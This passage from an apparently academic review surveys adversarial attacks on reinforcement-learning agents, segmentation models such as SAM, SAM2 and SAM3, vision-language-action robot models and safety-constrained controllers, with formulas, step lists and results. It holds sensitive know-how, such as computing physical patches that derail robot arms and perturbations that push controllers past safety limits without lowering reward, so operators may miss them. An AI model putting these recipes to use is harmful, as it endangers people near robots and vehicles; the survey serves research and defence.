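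The cautious rule worked much better where the budget was small compared with the size of the world. On a continuous version of the board, the cautious agent's average return fell from 3.7 without an attack to 1.3 against a trained attacker, while the ordinary agent's fell from 4.1 to −18.1. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, Venkatesh and colleagues added the cautious rule to an ordinary network without further training. The network then kept the full score of 500 under a search for harmful perturbations, compared with 300 under the greedy rule.

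In these two tests, the agent had an exact model of how its actions change the world, which few real robots have. Each decision also took about 2 times as long on the continuous board and 34 times as long in CartPole.

The experiments also show that a tester can easily overrate an agent with memory. On the 5 × 5 board, the agent with pessimistic values and the cautious rule averaged −159 against attackers that saw only the true state, but −435 against attackers that could also see its list of possible states. The proof that an attacker faces an ordinary MDP assumes a victim without memory. ATLA's results for agents with an LSTM could therefore also be too favourable if the attackers in those tests could not take the agents' memory into account.

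### Detecting a false observation

Wu and colleagues list detection as a separate class of defence, in which the agent looks for signs of tampering instead of having to withstand every false observation. One simple detector raises an alarm when no state on the list of possible states fits the current observation. But an attacker who stays within the assumed budget never triggers this alarm, because the true state always remains on the list. Venkatesh and colleagues logged the list over 50 seeds, and it never became empty.

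A stricter detector assumes the last observation is true and checks whether the next one could follow from it. If an agent on the 5 × 5 board observes itself in one corner and then in the middle one step later, at least one of those observations was false. This check would catch many attacks that choose each perturbation separately, since their false observations need not be consistent with one another.

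An attacker can avoid detection by making the false observations consistent with the agent's moves. For example, the attacker could report every position as one square to the left of the true one, starting from the first step. Each move then changes the reported position exactly as the agent expects. If either position reaches a side wall, the gap between them closes, and the reports still make sense. The agent can discover the deception only from something the attacker does not control, such as a reward that fails to arrive when the agent seems to have reached the gold.

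Franzmeyer and colleagues call these attacks illusory. In the strictest form, observations and actions follow the same probabilities as they would without an attack, so no statistical test of them can detect the attack. They also trained attackers to keep their false observations approximately consistent, and found that both automatic detectors and people had much more difficulty detecting these attacks than earlier ones. Consistency limits the attacker somewhat, because the most harmful false observation at one step may not follow from what the agent saw before.

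## 2023 to 2026: attacks on segmentation models that take prompts

Meta released the Segment Anything Model (SAM) in April 2023. Unlike earlier segmentation networks, SAM takes a prompt along with the image, such as a click on an object or a box around it. It returns a mask, the set of pixels that belong to the object, without naming the object.

A large image encoder turns the image into a grid of features. A much smaller decoder combines the features with the prompt and gives each pixel a number, and the pixels with positive numbers form the mask. The encoder runs once per image, so if a user clicks on ten objects, only the decoder runs ten times.

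An attacker therefore has no class label to change. The attacker also does not know where the user will click, and a perturbation that ruins the mask for one click may leave the masks for other clicks intact.

### Removing the mask

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Attack-SAM*, made the mask's disappearance the goal. SAM usually gives background pixels a value of about −10, so they pushed the value yᵢ of every pixel i down to that level by minimising

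loss = average of [max(yᵢ, −10) + 10]²

The maximum keeps pixels that are already below −10 from contributing to the gradient. Without it, the attack would waste part of the budget raising a pixel from −15 to −10.

Zhang and colleagues scored the attack by the overlap (IoU) between SAM's masks before and after it, so an attack with no effect scores 1. With a budget of 8/255, FGSM lowered the overlap to 0.48 and ten steps of PGD to 0.05. Without the maximum in the loss, PGD lowered it only to 0.16. In most cases, the researchers could also make SAM produce a mask of their choice, such as one from a different image.

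A perturbation computed for one click worked less well when the user clicked elsewhere, leaving an overlap of 0.42. Computing the perturbation for 100 clicks at once lowered the overlap to 0.12, and using 400 clicks lowered it to 0.10. *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (2024) describes an attack that hides an object wherever the user clicks within a chosen box. The attack also worked against real SAM services.

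### Attacking the encoder

Croce and Hein (2023), in *Segment (Almost) Nothing*, avoided the need to guess the prompt. SAM's encoder processes the image separately from the prompt, so they attacked its features directly. If φ(x) is the encoder's output for image x, the attacker maximises

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

If the features change enough, the decoder has little useful information left, whatever the prompt. Croce and Hein tested this on 589 objects in 100 ADE20K images, with one click on each object at the point farthest from its edge. They also computed a universal perturbation from 100 other images. The table gives the average IoU (in %) with the true masks.

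| Perturbation | None | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed for each image | 59.9 | 16.7 | 11.6 | 9.4 | 7.3 |
| Universal | 59.9 | 59.0 | 45.1 | 20.1 | 11.2 |

Changing each pixel by one brightness level was enough to ruin most masks if the attacker knew the image. The universal perturbation had almost no effect at that size. Extra clicks generally did not help SAM recover the object.

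SAM can also segment several crops of an image separately and merge the results. This recovered some objects, especially small ones, probably because each crop contains only part of the perturbation. Croce and Hein then used a random crop in 80% of the attack's steps, which did more damage when SAM segmented crops and slightly less in its standard mode. Transfer to another model was a bigger obstacle, as their universal perturbation for SAM had little effect on SEEM, a promptable model with a different encoder, even at 8/255.

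### One perturbation for every image and prompt

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SAM Meets UAP*, also computed a universal perturbation for SAM, using contrastive learning, which trains by comparing pairs of features. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2024), in *DarkSAM*, attacked the masks instead. For each training image, they gave SAM random prompts and merged the resulting masks into one outline of everything SAM had found. They then pushed mask values inside the outline below zero and values outside it above zero. An inverted mask has no overlap with the correct one, so an overlap score near zero does not necessarily mean that SAM found nothing.

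DarkSAM also concentrates the perturbation in fine textures and limits changes to coarse shapes, because earlier research found that SAM relies more on texture than on shape. Zhou and colleagues computed each perturbation from 100 images and tested it on 2,000 images from each data set. The table gives SAM's mIoU (in %).

| Prompt and source of the perturbation | ADE20K | COCO | Cityscapes | SA-1B |
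|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click, no attack | 65.4 | 62.8 | 50.7 | 77.2 |
| Click, from SA-1B images | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Click, from Cityscapes images | 10.5 | 22.2 | 0.1 | 22.1 |
| Box, no attack | 74.6 | 79.0 | 64.6 | 89.4 |
| Box, from SA-1B images | 16.8 | 27.4 | 9.2 | 5.2 |

Perturbations computed from SA-1B, the varied collection that Meta used to train SAM, transferred well to other data sets, while those computed from the street scenes of Cityscapes transferred less well. SAM was more robust when prompted with boxes than with clicks, probably because a box also gives the object's size and position.

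### Video and the memory of earlier frames

SAM2, released in 2024, follows an object through a video. The user gives a prompt on the first frame only. For each later frame, SAM2 combines the new image features with stored features from the first frame and several recent frames, predicts a mask, and adds the result to its memory.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Vanish into Thin Air* that attacks designed for SAM work poorly against SAM2. DarkSAM, with a budget of 10/255, reduced SAM's average score on two video data sets by 98%, but SAM2's by only 22%. In their examples, perturbing a single frame in the middle of a video did little damage, because SAM2's memory of clean frames still showed where the object was. Perturbing the earlier frames noticeably worsened the current frame's mask.

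UAP-SAM2 is a universal attack that adds the same perturbation to every video frame. To work with unknown prompts, it divides each training frame into 256 regions and places a random prompt in each. It then optimizes the perturbation to make SAM2 label object pixels as background, and to move the encoder's features away from those of the clean frame and towards those of other videos. It also makes the features of consecutive frames less alike, so that SAM2's memory of earlier frames no longer matches later ones.

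The table gives the mIoU (in %) of the smallest SAM2 model with click prompts, on 15 frames from each test video. Zhou and colleagues adapted seven older attacks for comparison, and the middle row gives the mIoU under the strongest of these for each data set. Without an attack, the SAM2 models averaged over 76% across video and image tests.

| Attack, budget 10/255 | YouTube-VOS | DAVIS | MOSE |
|---|---|---|---|
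| Strongest older attack | 42.6 | 52.3 | 50.8 |
| UAP-SAM2 | 37.0 | 42.5 | 33.7 |

UAP-SAM2 was the strongest attack on all three data sets, but SAM2 still kept about half its usual score. This may be partly because the attack was weak. When Zhou and colleagues computed perturbations separately for each input, at 8/255, SAM2 scored 45.4%, 41.6% and 46.6%, which was higher than under UAP-SAM2 on two of the three data sets. A perturbation fitted to one input should do much more damage than a universal one, and the slightly smaller budget is unlikely to explain the higher scores.

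### An error that stays in memory

SAM2 stores each mask in a memory that affects the next mask, so an attacker can alter one frame and damage the masks of many later, unaltered ones. Unlike a reinforcement-learning policy, SAM2 takes no actions, so a wrong mask cannot change what the camera records next.

*Distractors are the Real Enemy* (Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues, 2026) introduces DistractAttack, which looks for regions that SAM2 might confuse with the object, such as a similar animal nearby. The attack runs the clean and altered videos in parallel and collects regions that resemble the object, appear in the decoder's rejected masks, or attract the decoder's attention as the attack progresses. It then suppresses the true mask, encourages a mask on those regions, and makes the object's features resemble theirs.

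The attack has two versions, both tested on the large SAM2.1 model with 100-frame videos. One adds a fixed perturbation to every frame, with a budget of 8/255. The other alters only the first frame, with a budget of 4/255. The table gives the average overlap between predicted and true boxes, and J&F, which averages the IoU of the mask and the accuracy of its outline.

| Attack | Box overlap | J&F (%) |
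|---|---|---|
| None | 0.836 | 87.2 |
| Every frame, 8/255 | 0.420 | 51.0 |
| First frame only, 4/255 | 0.076 | 19.6 |

Altering only the first frame did far more damage than altering every frame, even with half the budget. The first-frame perturbation has to work on only one image, while the attack on every frame uses a single perturbation that has to work on all of them. SAM2 also keeps its memory of the first frame for the whole video. After the first-frame attack, it returned an empty mask for 66% of the frames in which the object was visible. R2-Dreamer, the agent with memory in the ARB4WM tests, corrected most of the damage after a few clean frames, but SAM2 did not.

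In Gebremedhin and colleagues' comparison, attacking the first frame with VOSPGD, a 2023 attack designed for video, reduced SAM2's J&F to 24.5%, while DarkSAM reduced it only to 57.6%. Zhou and colleagues had concluded in 2025 that attacks on the first frame have limited effect, but they tested this with DarkSAM. Their conclusion therefore reflected the choice of attack more than any robustness in SAM2.

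*Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation*, from November 2026, explains why removing a mask may not remove the object from memory. The model stores information from both the mask and the pixel scores used to make it. If an attack lowers the object's scores to −1 while the background's scores stay at −10, the mask is empty. The stored information still distinguishes the object from the background, so the model may find the object again later.

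The paper's universal attack, AUV, changes the stored features directly. On the first frame, it moves them towards what the model would store for an empty mask. On later frames, it targets the features computed by combining the image with the model's memory. It minimises the average of ‖A(u) − μ‖², where A(u) is the feature vector at position u and μ is the average over all positions, so that no position stands out as the object.

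On SAM3, the successor to SAM2, AUV lowered J&F on DAVIS from 92.2% to 8.4%, while UAP-SAM2 lowered it to 55.4% with the same training and budget (10/255). These figures are for prompts that give the object's full mask on the first frame. Applying AUV only to the first frame gave a J&F of 23.3%, and applying it to every frame except the first gave 9.6%. A universal perturbation cannot fit the first frame as closely as DistractAttack does, which probably explains why the later frames matter more here.

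Attacking the memory also depends less on the type of prompt. The stored features were almost the same whether the user gave a mask, a click or a box, with cosine similarities of at least 0.98, compared with 0.61 to 0.86 for the decoder's features. A perturbation computed with mask prompts lowered J&F on DAVIS to 7.1% when the model was prompted with clicks and 7.6% with boxes.

### Text prompts and SAM3

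SAM3 also accepts short phrases, such as "yellow bus", and segments every matching object. It gives each candidate object i a score

sᵢ = σ(ℓᵢ) · σ(p)

where σ converts a number into a probability, ℓᵢ measures how well the candidate matches the phrase, and p measures whether the image contains anything that matches. SAM3 keeps candidates that score above 0.5. If an attack lowers σ(p) to 0.5, every candidate disappears, however well it matches.

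In *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026) combined an attack on these scores with attacks on the encoder's features and the shape of the masks. They measured mask average precision (AP), which is high when a model finds every object accurately and makes few false detections. With a budget of 8/255, their universal perturbation lowered the average AP over five data sets from 59.4% to 18.7%. Without further training, the same perturbation lowered AP on the updated SAM3.1 from 45.8% to 13.7%.

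The shared factor σ(p), which the paper describes as a new weakness, played a smaller role in its tests than that description suggests. AP stayed at 57.3% when the score part of the attack targeted only p, but fell to 37.5% when it targeted only ℓᵢ and to 18.7% when it targeted the product. Removing the attack on the encoder's features weakened the method more than removing any other part.

*Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdvPCS, an attack in which a single perturbation works for clicks, boxes and text. During training, AdvPCS tries several versions of each prompt, such as rephrased text or larger boxes, and optimises the perturbation against the version for which SAM3 is most confident. At a perturbation budget of 10/255, it lowered SAM3's mIoU from 81.7% to 2.5% on images and from 77.7% to 18.3% on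 video.

The two papers report very different results for UAP-SAM2. Wang and colleagues found that it lowered SAM3's AP only from 59.4% to 56.8%, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that it lowered mIoU on images from 81.7% to 11.6%. Training time probably explains much of the difference. Wang and colleagues used 200 updates, two for each of 100 images, while Zhou and colleagues used 1,500 frames for 15 epochs, or 22,500 updates if each update used one frame. The budgets and metrics also differed. A short training run can make a universal attack look harmless, just as a short PGD attack made early segmentation networks look robust.

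### Do large training sets help?

Meta trained SAM on 11 million images with more than a billion masks. Zhou and colleagues suggested in 2025 that SAM2's varied training data might contribute to its robustness, but did not test this. The AUV results give a rough comparison, because the attack was computed separately for each model. XMem and Cutie are older video models with much smaller training sets. The table gives scores (in %) with mask prompts before and after the attack.

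| Model | DAVIS | YouTube-VOS |
|---|---|---|
| XMem (2022) | 86.2 / 24.0 | 85.5 / 26.3 |
| Cutie (2024) | 87.9 / 18.3 | 87.0 / 22.4 |
| SAM2.1, tiny | 88.8 / 17.8 | 87.4 / 25.0 |
| SAM2.1, base plus | 89.0 / 12.1 | 88.0 / 19.2 |
| SAM3 | 92.2 / 8.4 | 89.7 / 14.0 |

The models with more training data did better on clean video and generally worse under attack. The models also differ in design and size, so the table does not show that more data makes a model more vulnerable to attack. It also provides no evidence that large training sets alone make a model robust. Isolating the effect of data would require training one design on different amounts of it.

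### Defences for promptable models

Gebremedhin and colleagues tested two defences on SAM2.1 and recomputed their attack against each. One is Robust-SAM, a 2025 method that trains a small set of the encoder's parameters on attacked images. The other gives less weight to memories in which the model has low confidence. Together, the defences raised the box overlap from 0.420 to 0.532 when the attack altered every frame, and from 0.076 to 0.133 when it altered only the first frame. Both improved scores are still far below the score of 0.836 without an attack.

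Wang and colleagues tried to defend SAM3 by asking for the same object in several phrasings and combining the answers, but this lowered AP on clean images to 16.6%. They also retrained the parts of the model that score candidates, using clean and attacked images. Clean AP was then 60.6%, and AP under the original perturbation was 20.8%, only two points higher than without retraining. A new perturbation computed against the retrained model did less damage, leaving an AP of 32.3%, but this does not make the model more robust because an attacker can keep using the original.

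## 2024 to 2026: robots, world-model agents and safety-constrained controllers

Before 2024, researchers mostly attacked small policies, each trained to play one game or control one simulated body. Many newer robots run a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a single large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. An attack on a VLA model can make a real robot arm knock over a bottle, and the attacker can target the model at several points.

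### How a VLA model turns an instruction into a movement

An image encoder cuts the camera picture into small squares and turns each one into a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes its content. A language encoder turns the words of the instruction into feature vectors too. A large pretrained network, the backbone, combines the two sets of vectors and produces a movement.

OpenVLA, the usual target in these experiments, generates movements token by token, much as a chatbot generates text. Some of its tokens stand for numbers, and seven numbers make one movement of the arm: three for the change in position, three for the rotation and one for the gripper. π0 and RDT instead start from random numbers and refine them into a short sequence of continuous-valued movements, often called an action chunk.

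Taowen Wang and colleagues published the earliest patches for VLA models in 2024, and these target the action output. One, UADA, pushes OpenVLA's action tokens as far as possible from the correct values. Another, UPA, turns the arm away from its intended direction. Both need gradients through the whole model, and each depends on details of OpenVLA or of the arm it controls. Later attacks targeted the model's internal features or the arm's path.

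### A patch that scrambles the features

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, attacked the feature vectors, so they needed the weights of the encoders but not those of the backbone. Their patch covers 50 × 50 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, about 5% of it. They optimised it for two goals. One is to change how well each part of the image matches each word:

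(1/NM) Σᵢⱼ |cos(pᵢ, wⱼ) − cos(p′ᵢ, wⱼ)|

Here pᵢ is the vector for the i-th of N image squares without the patch, p′ᵢ is the vector for the same square with the patch, wⱼ is the vector for the j-th of M word tokens, and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The other goal, which has four times the weight, is to make each p′ᵢ hard to match to its pᵢ.

They tested the patch on LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of ten tasks for a robot arm: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The table gives failure rates averaged over the four groups. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA.

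| Model | No patch | Random patch | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
| π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% |
| OpenVLA with a retrained image encoder | 26.8% | 27.2% | 65.8% |

The adversarial patch raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 75 percentage points, but a patch of random noise raised it by 21. Patch experiments without this control therefore overstate how much the computed pattern matters.

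OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also use a camera on the robot's wrist, and this second view may help them resist attack. Xu and colleagues pasted a separately computed patch into each camera's image. A single printed patch could not match both patches, so the results for these two models may overstate the effect of a printed patch on a table.

The computed patches look somewhat like robot arms. Xu and colleagues suggest that the image encoders have overfitted to the arm, which appears in nearly every training picture. π0's training included wrist-camera images from the start, which could explain its lower failure rate, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

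The last row of the table shows their defence. They retrained only the image encoder, so that its features for a patched image would match the original encoder's features for the clean one. This removed almost all the harm from random patches, but the model still failed two thirds of its tasks under the new computed patch. It failed even more often under UADA, at an average rate of 78.3%, although UADA had been slightly weaker than the new patch before the retraining. The encoder had apparently learned to resist the kind of patch it trained on better than other kinds.

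### Attacks through words, images or both

In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran twenty attacks on an OpenVLA model in the same simulator. The attacks, collectively called VLA-Fool, alter the instruction, the image or both.

A patch on the robot's arm made every task fail, and a patch made to resemble an object on the table caused failures in about 75% of attempts. Attacks that altered both the image and the words to create a mismatch between them had average failure rates between 96% and 100%. Some crude disturbances were nearly as effective. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, caused an 85% failure rate without any optimisation, and a string of random code after the instruction caused 82%. The Atari agents of 2017, by contrast, had tolerated a fair amount of random noise.

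Yan and colleagues report failure rates above 60% in every category, which is true of the category averages (62% for text, 65% for images and 97% for both). Nine of the twenty attacks, however, averaged only 40% to 56%. Their results table has no failure rate without an attack, and in Xu and colleagues' tests OpenVLA failed a quarter of the tasks undisturbed. Each attempt also ended after 200 steps, while other tests allow up to 520 for the Long tasks, so some attempts may have failed only because they ran out of time.

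Several text attacks also change what the instruction means. If an attack replaces "the black bowl" with "the one", a person might pick up the wrong object too, so such failures are weak evidence about the model's robustness.

Yan and colleagues conclude that breaking the match between image and text is both sufficient and necessary to make the robot fail. The high failure rates support sufficiency, but to support necessity they would have to show that the robot never fails while the match stays intact.

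### A patch computed from the start of a task

An attacker who wants to put a real patch in front of a robot cannot record the whole task in advance, because the patch itself will change what happens. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, computed a patch from only the first K frames and left it unchanged in all later ones:

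1. Record the first K frames and the positions of the gripper.
2. In the last recorded frame, find the region that gets the most attention from the words of the instruction. This is where the patch goes. It measures 42 × 42 pixels.
3. Draw 100 possible directions of travel at random and choose the one that would bend the gripper's path most sharply.
4. Optimise the patch on the recorded frames.

The last step maximises

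Σₜ Σₙ dₙₜ² + 12 · Σₜ cos(vₜ, u)

where dₙₜ is how far the patch moves the model's focus for noun n in frame t, vₜ is the direction in which the patched model would move the gripper, and u is the direction chosen in step 3. The first term makes the model lose track of the objects in the instruction, and the second makes the arm swerve. The attacker still needs information from inside the model, including its attention.

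When computed from 30 recorded frames, the new attack made OpenVLA fail between 73% and 91% of attempts in the four groups of tasks, or 81% on average. UADA, computed from the same frames, averaged 59%. With ten frames, the new attack averaged 59% and UADA 24%, so the new attack needs far fewer frames to be as effective. Both terms of its objective contribute, since removing either one lowered the 30-frame average to about two thirds.

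These rates include tasks that would have failed without an attack, and they are hard to compare with those of Xu and colleagues. With ten frames, only 12% of the Long tasks failed under UADA, but Xu and colleagues measured a 48% failure rate on Long tasks with no patch, so the two test set-ups must differ in some important way.

Wang and colleagues also printed the patch, 18 cm on a side, and mounted it facing the camera above a real arm controlled by OpenVLA. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between bowls, with 50 attempts in each condition. They compared the patch with an undisturbed workspace, not with an ordinary picture of the same size. Judging by Xu and colleagues' random patches, an ordinary picture might have caused some of the failures, but probably not most.

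Computing the patch took about 50 seconds on a data-centre processor, and an attacker would also have to print it. So the attacker would probably record one run of a task and disrupt a later one.

### A textured ball on the table

A flat patch works best when it faces the camera. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead put an adversarial pattern on a ball with a 3 cm radius, which looks similar from every side, and placed the ball at random in the robot's workspace. They designed a single texture to work across tasks and against both π0 and RDT.

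They treated both models as black boxes and estimated the gradient by simultaneous perturbation. If P is the texture and Δ is a random pattern of +1s and −1s, the estimate is

∇L ≈ [L(P + cΔ) − L(P − cΔ)] / 2c · Δ

This method changes the whole texture at once and needs only two evaluations per estimate, unlike Pan and colleagues' pixel-by-pixel queries. But each estimate is very noisy, and each evaluation requires running a whole simulated task. The optimisation took about a week. The loss L rewards failed tasks, abrupt changes of direction and deviations from the normal path, with late deviations counting most.

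The simulated tests covered thirteen tasks for a two-armed robot with three cameras. The hard version of each task adds clutter and random lighting. The averages in the table come from the per-task results and differ slightly from the ones printed in the paper.

| Model and setting | Success without the ball | Success with the ball | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDT, easy | 59.5% | 27.2% | 32.3 |
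| RDT, hard | 33.2% | 2.0% | 31.2 |
| π0, easy | 76.7% | 36.8% | 39.9 |
| π0, hard | 35.7% | 1.8% | 33.8 |

The paper's headline reduction of 31.2% to 39.9% is therefore in percentage points. In relative terms, the ball removed about half of the successes in the easy setting and about 95% in the hard one.

In five real-robot tasks, average success fell by 25.6 points for RDT (from 43.2% to 17.6%) and by 31.8 points for π0 (from 60.2% to 28.4%). Yang and colleagues also report "transfer rates" of 81.4% and 82.2%, the share of the simulated effect that carried over to the real robot. They do not report a test with a plain ball. An unfamiliar object on the table could disturb a robot whatever the object's texture, especially in the hard setting, where clutter alone had already cut success sharply.

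The ball had less effect when it was in view of fewer cameras. In simulation, the drop shrank to between 14 and 19 points when the ball was in view of only one of the three cameras.

### Agents that act on an internal prediction

A world-model agent learns to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions. An encoder compresses the agent's observations into an internal state, a dynamics model predicts how that state will change, and the policy chooses actions from the state instead of the raw image. A perturbed image can therefore distort both the agent's estimate of the present and the predictions it makes from that estimate.

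*WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) addressed the difficulty of comparing attack settings when testing such agents. An attack's strength depends on its type, budget, number of steps and other settings, and trying each combination means running whole episodes.

WMAttack automates the choice of attack settings. It compares the agent's internal states on a new task with those from earlier tasks, and starts from the settings that worked best on the most similar tasks. A small language model then proposes new settings, which the system tests in short runs, and the results guide the next proposals. An attack scores higher if it reduces the agent's return more and changes a larger share of its actions, and lower if it takes more computing time or varies more between runs.

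Guo and colleagues measured damage as the loss of return divided by one plus the size of the normal return, so a value near 1 means that the agent lost nearly all of its normal return. On 26 Atari games, WMAttack averaged 1.03 against the DreamerV3 agent, compared with 0.45 for settings drawn at random and 0.50 for another automated search. Without the game Private Eye, where WMAttack scored 7.15, the averages are 0.79, 0.41 and 0.42, so WMAttack still did nearly twice as much damage. On 20 simulated control tasks it averaged 0.68, compared with 0.35 and 0.32. WMAttack also ran for longer, about twice as long on the control tasks, which may explain part of its lead.

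No single attack was best on every task. A form of PGD was best on 17 of the Atari games, while FAB, which searches for the nearest input that changes the decision, was best on 14 of the control tasks. In Private Eye, FAB raised the agent's score.

The search also gives some evidence about when to attack. One setting puts more effort into moments when the policy strongly prefers one action, much like the preference gap of Lin and colleagues. The best attack used this setting in 23 of the 26 Atari games but only 7 of the 20 control tasks. The setting can also save computing time, which raises the score, so its success on Atari does not prove that those moments matter most.

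### Breaking a limit without losing reward

All the attacks on policies so far aim to lower the return or make a task fail. Some controllers also have to respect a safety limit, and training them means solving a constrained problem:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

J_r is the expected total reward. J_c is the expected total cost, which counts events such as speeding or leaving a corridor, and d is the most that J_c is allowed to be.

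An attack that lowers a controller's reward may not make it violate its safety constraint. For example, a car that stops in the road earns no reward but breaks no speed limit. Other attacks cause violations while raising the reward. Suppose a controller earns a point for every metre it drives and must stay below 10 km/h. Obeying the limit reduces its reward, so an attacker who makes it choose the action with the highest reward will make it speed. An operator who monitors only the return will not notice the problem.

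*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea with one attack that maximises the cost and another that maximises the reward. Attacks designed for ordinary policies were not always effective against safety-constrained ones. The reward-maximising attack caused unsafe behaviour while keeping the reward up. It should work only where the safety limit reduces the reward the controller can earn, since otherwise the most rewarding action is also safe.

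### Learning the limit from safe behaviour

The attacks of Liu and colleagues use the victim's own critics. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, replaced them with 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a practice environment for the same task. The attacker trains three models:

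- A substitute policy π̂, which learns the task in the practice environment.
- A score ĉ, which learns to tell the states in the safe recordings from those the substitute reaches. A state that earns reward but never appears in the recordings is probably forbidden. The substitute then learns to avoid high-scoring states, and the cycle repeats once.
- A prediction model f, which learns from the recordings how an action changes the next observation.

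At each step, the attacker runs 25 rounds of PGD to find the perturbation δ that maximises

ĉ(f(o, π̂(o + δ)))

where o is the true observation. As in Zhang and colleagues' corrected critic-guided attack, the perturbation enters only through the policy.

The table gives the average cost per episode at the largest budget tested for each task. The cost can rise by at most one per step.

| Simulated task | Longest episode | Cost without attack | Cost under attack |
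|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 300 steps | 1.1 | 124.8 |
| CarRun | 300 steps | 0.1 | 256.6 |
| DroneCircle | 300 steps | 0.2 | 54.8 |
| DroneRun | 300 steps | 0.0 | 256.1 |
| MetaDrive (driving) | 1,001 steps | 0.01 | 11.9 |

On MetaDrive, the return fell slightly, from 256.5 to 246.7, but the car was speeding for only about twelve steps per episode. On DroneRun, the drone broke its limits for most of the episode while keeping about 85% of its normal return.

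The attack did more damage than random perturbations in 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget, and less in the other three. At a budget of 0.10 on DroneRun, uniform random noise raised the cost to about 129, while the attack raised it to only 66. A controller that operates close to its limit can exceed that limit under almost any disturbance.

Total cost can also be misleading. On DroneCircle, as the budget grew from 0.01 to 0.20, the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. The drone broke its limit more often per step, but total cost fell at the larger budgets because the episodes had fewer steps.

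When Fan and colleagues used recordings of a different safe policy for the same task instead of the victim's own, the median attack did about as much damage. Keeping a controller's weights secret therefore gives little protection if someone has published demonstrations of the task.

They also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack, compared with none of 5 under random perturbations and none of 20 without perturbations. The attacker altered the compressed version of the camera image inside the control software, so the experiment shows what an intruder in the software could do. It does not test physical attacks, such as placing an object beside the track. It is also weak evidence that an attack can make a robot violate a limit unnoticed, because leaving the track reduces the robot's reward and ends the run, which an operator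 would certainly notice.

Among the defences, a smoothness penalty like that of SA-PPO worked best. At a budget of 0.10, one version cut the cost under attack on CarCircle from 96.8 to 0.8. Such penalties also lowered the normal return, in one case from 1,137 to 553 on DroneRun. Adversarial training helped against random noise but gave little protection against the attack on CarCircle and worsened results on DroneRun. Staying further from the limit was a simpler protection. CarRun controllers that drove more slowly had 7% to 15% lower return and zero cost at budgets up to 0.10.

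### Teams that share a limit

When several agents share a safety limit, the ones that are not under attack may compensate for the others. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built this response into their attack. They choose the actions to induce by solving

max over a_M of min over ν of Q(s, a_M, a_U + ν)

where a_M are the actions of the attacked agents, a_U those of the others, and ν is a limited adjustment that the others might make. Q estimates either the cost or the reward. The attacker then looks for small changes to the attacked agents' observations that produce the chosen actions.

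In one test, six agents jointly controlled a simulated robot hand, and the attacker altered the observations of three. Against agents trained with a method called MAPPO-Lag, the attack raised the safety cost from 0 to 21.4, while the reward went from 618.7 to 626.6, a change well within the variation between episodes. An attack that maximised cost without accounting for how the other agents would respond reached 18.6. Both costs had standard deviations above 9, so it is uncertain whether modelling those responses helps the attacker.

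Random noise and the maximal action difference attack left the cost at zero even with three agents under attack. The team of agents may have compensated, or those disturbances may never have pushed it towards the limit.

Zhu and colleagues also proved that the extra cost grows at most with the square of the number of attacked agents. The measured cost grew more slowly, from 8.3 with one attacked agent to 10.7 with two and 21.4 with three.

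### When feedback corrects an error and when it does not

A robot that looks again after every movement can correct a mistake, as the Pong agents did when an attacker altered only every tenth frame. A patch on the table, however, appears in every image the robot uses to correct itself. Wang and colleagues found that under UPA the arm usually strayed briefly and then recovered. Under their stronger patch, the arm tried to recover, but the patch kept diverting it. The dirty-road patches for cars also rely on staying in view from one frame to the next.

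A robot is more likely to recover when the errors an attack causes point in different directions. On Fan and colleagues' track, random perturbations never drove the robot off, because their effects on the steering largely cancelled out over time. Perturbations with the same limit per value, but recomputed at each step to serve a single harmful goal, drove it off in a median of 93 steps.

Wang and colleagues report that robots often corrected small deviations in the short Spatial tasks, while deviations accumulated in the Long ones. Higher failure rates on long tasks do not prove that errors accumulate, because a longer task also offers more chances to fail. Xu and colleagues' results for OpenVLA-OFT allow a rough check. The patch made the model fail 39.7% of the Spatial tasks, which other tests limit to 220 steps. If the risk per step were constant, the model would fail about 70% of the Long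 tasks over their 520 steps. It failed 86.4%, which suggests some accumulation. But it also failed 80.8% of the Goal tasks, which have a limit of 300 steps, so the kind of task matters at least as much as its length.

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the effect of an attack depended heavily on the kind of control task. The table compares how often the strongest attack changed DreamerV3's action with how much of its return the agent lost.

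| Task | Steps with a changed action | Return lost |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with an arm (easy) | 94% | 14% |
| Stand on two legs | 92% | 15% |
| Keep a pole balanced (sparse reward) | 55% | 95% |
| Swing up a two-part pendulum | 33% | 99% |

An arm that drifts away from its target can move back, and the arm performed well even though the attack changed almost every action. A pole that has started to fall soon tips too far for the cart to bring it upright. The measure counts any change above a small threshold, so some of the changes in the first two tasks may have been slight.

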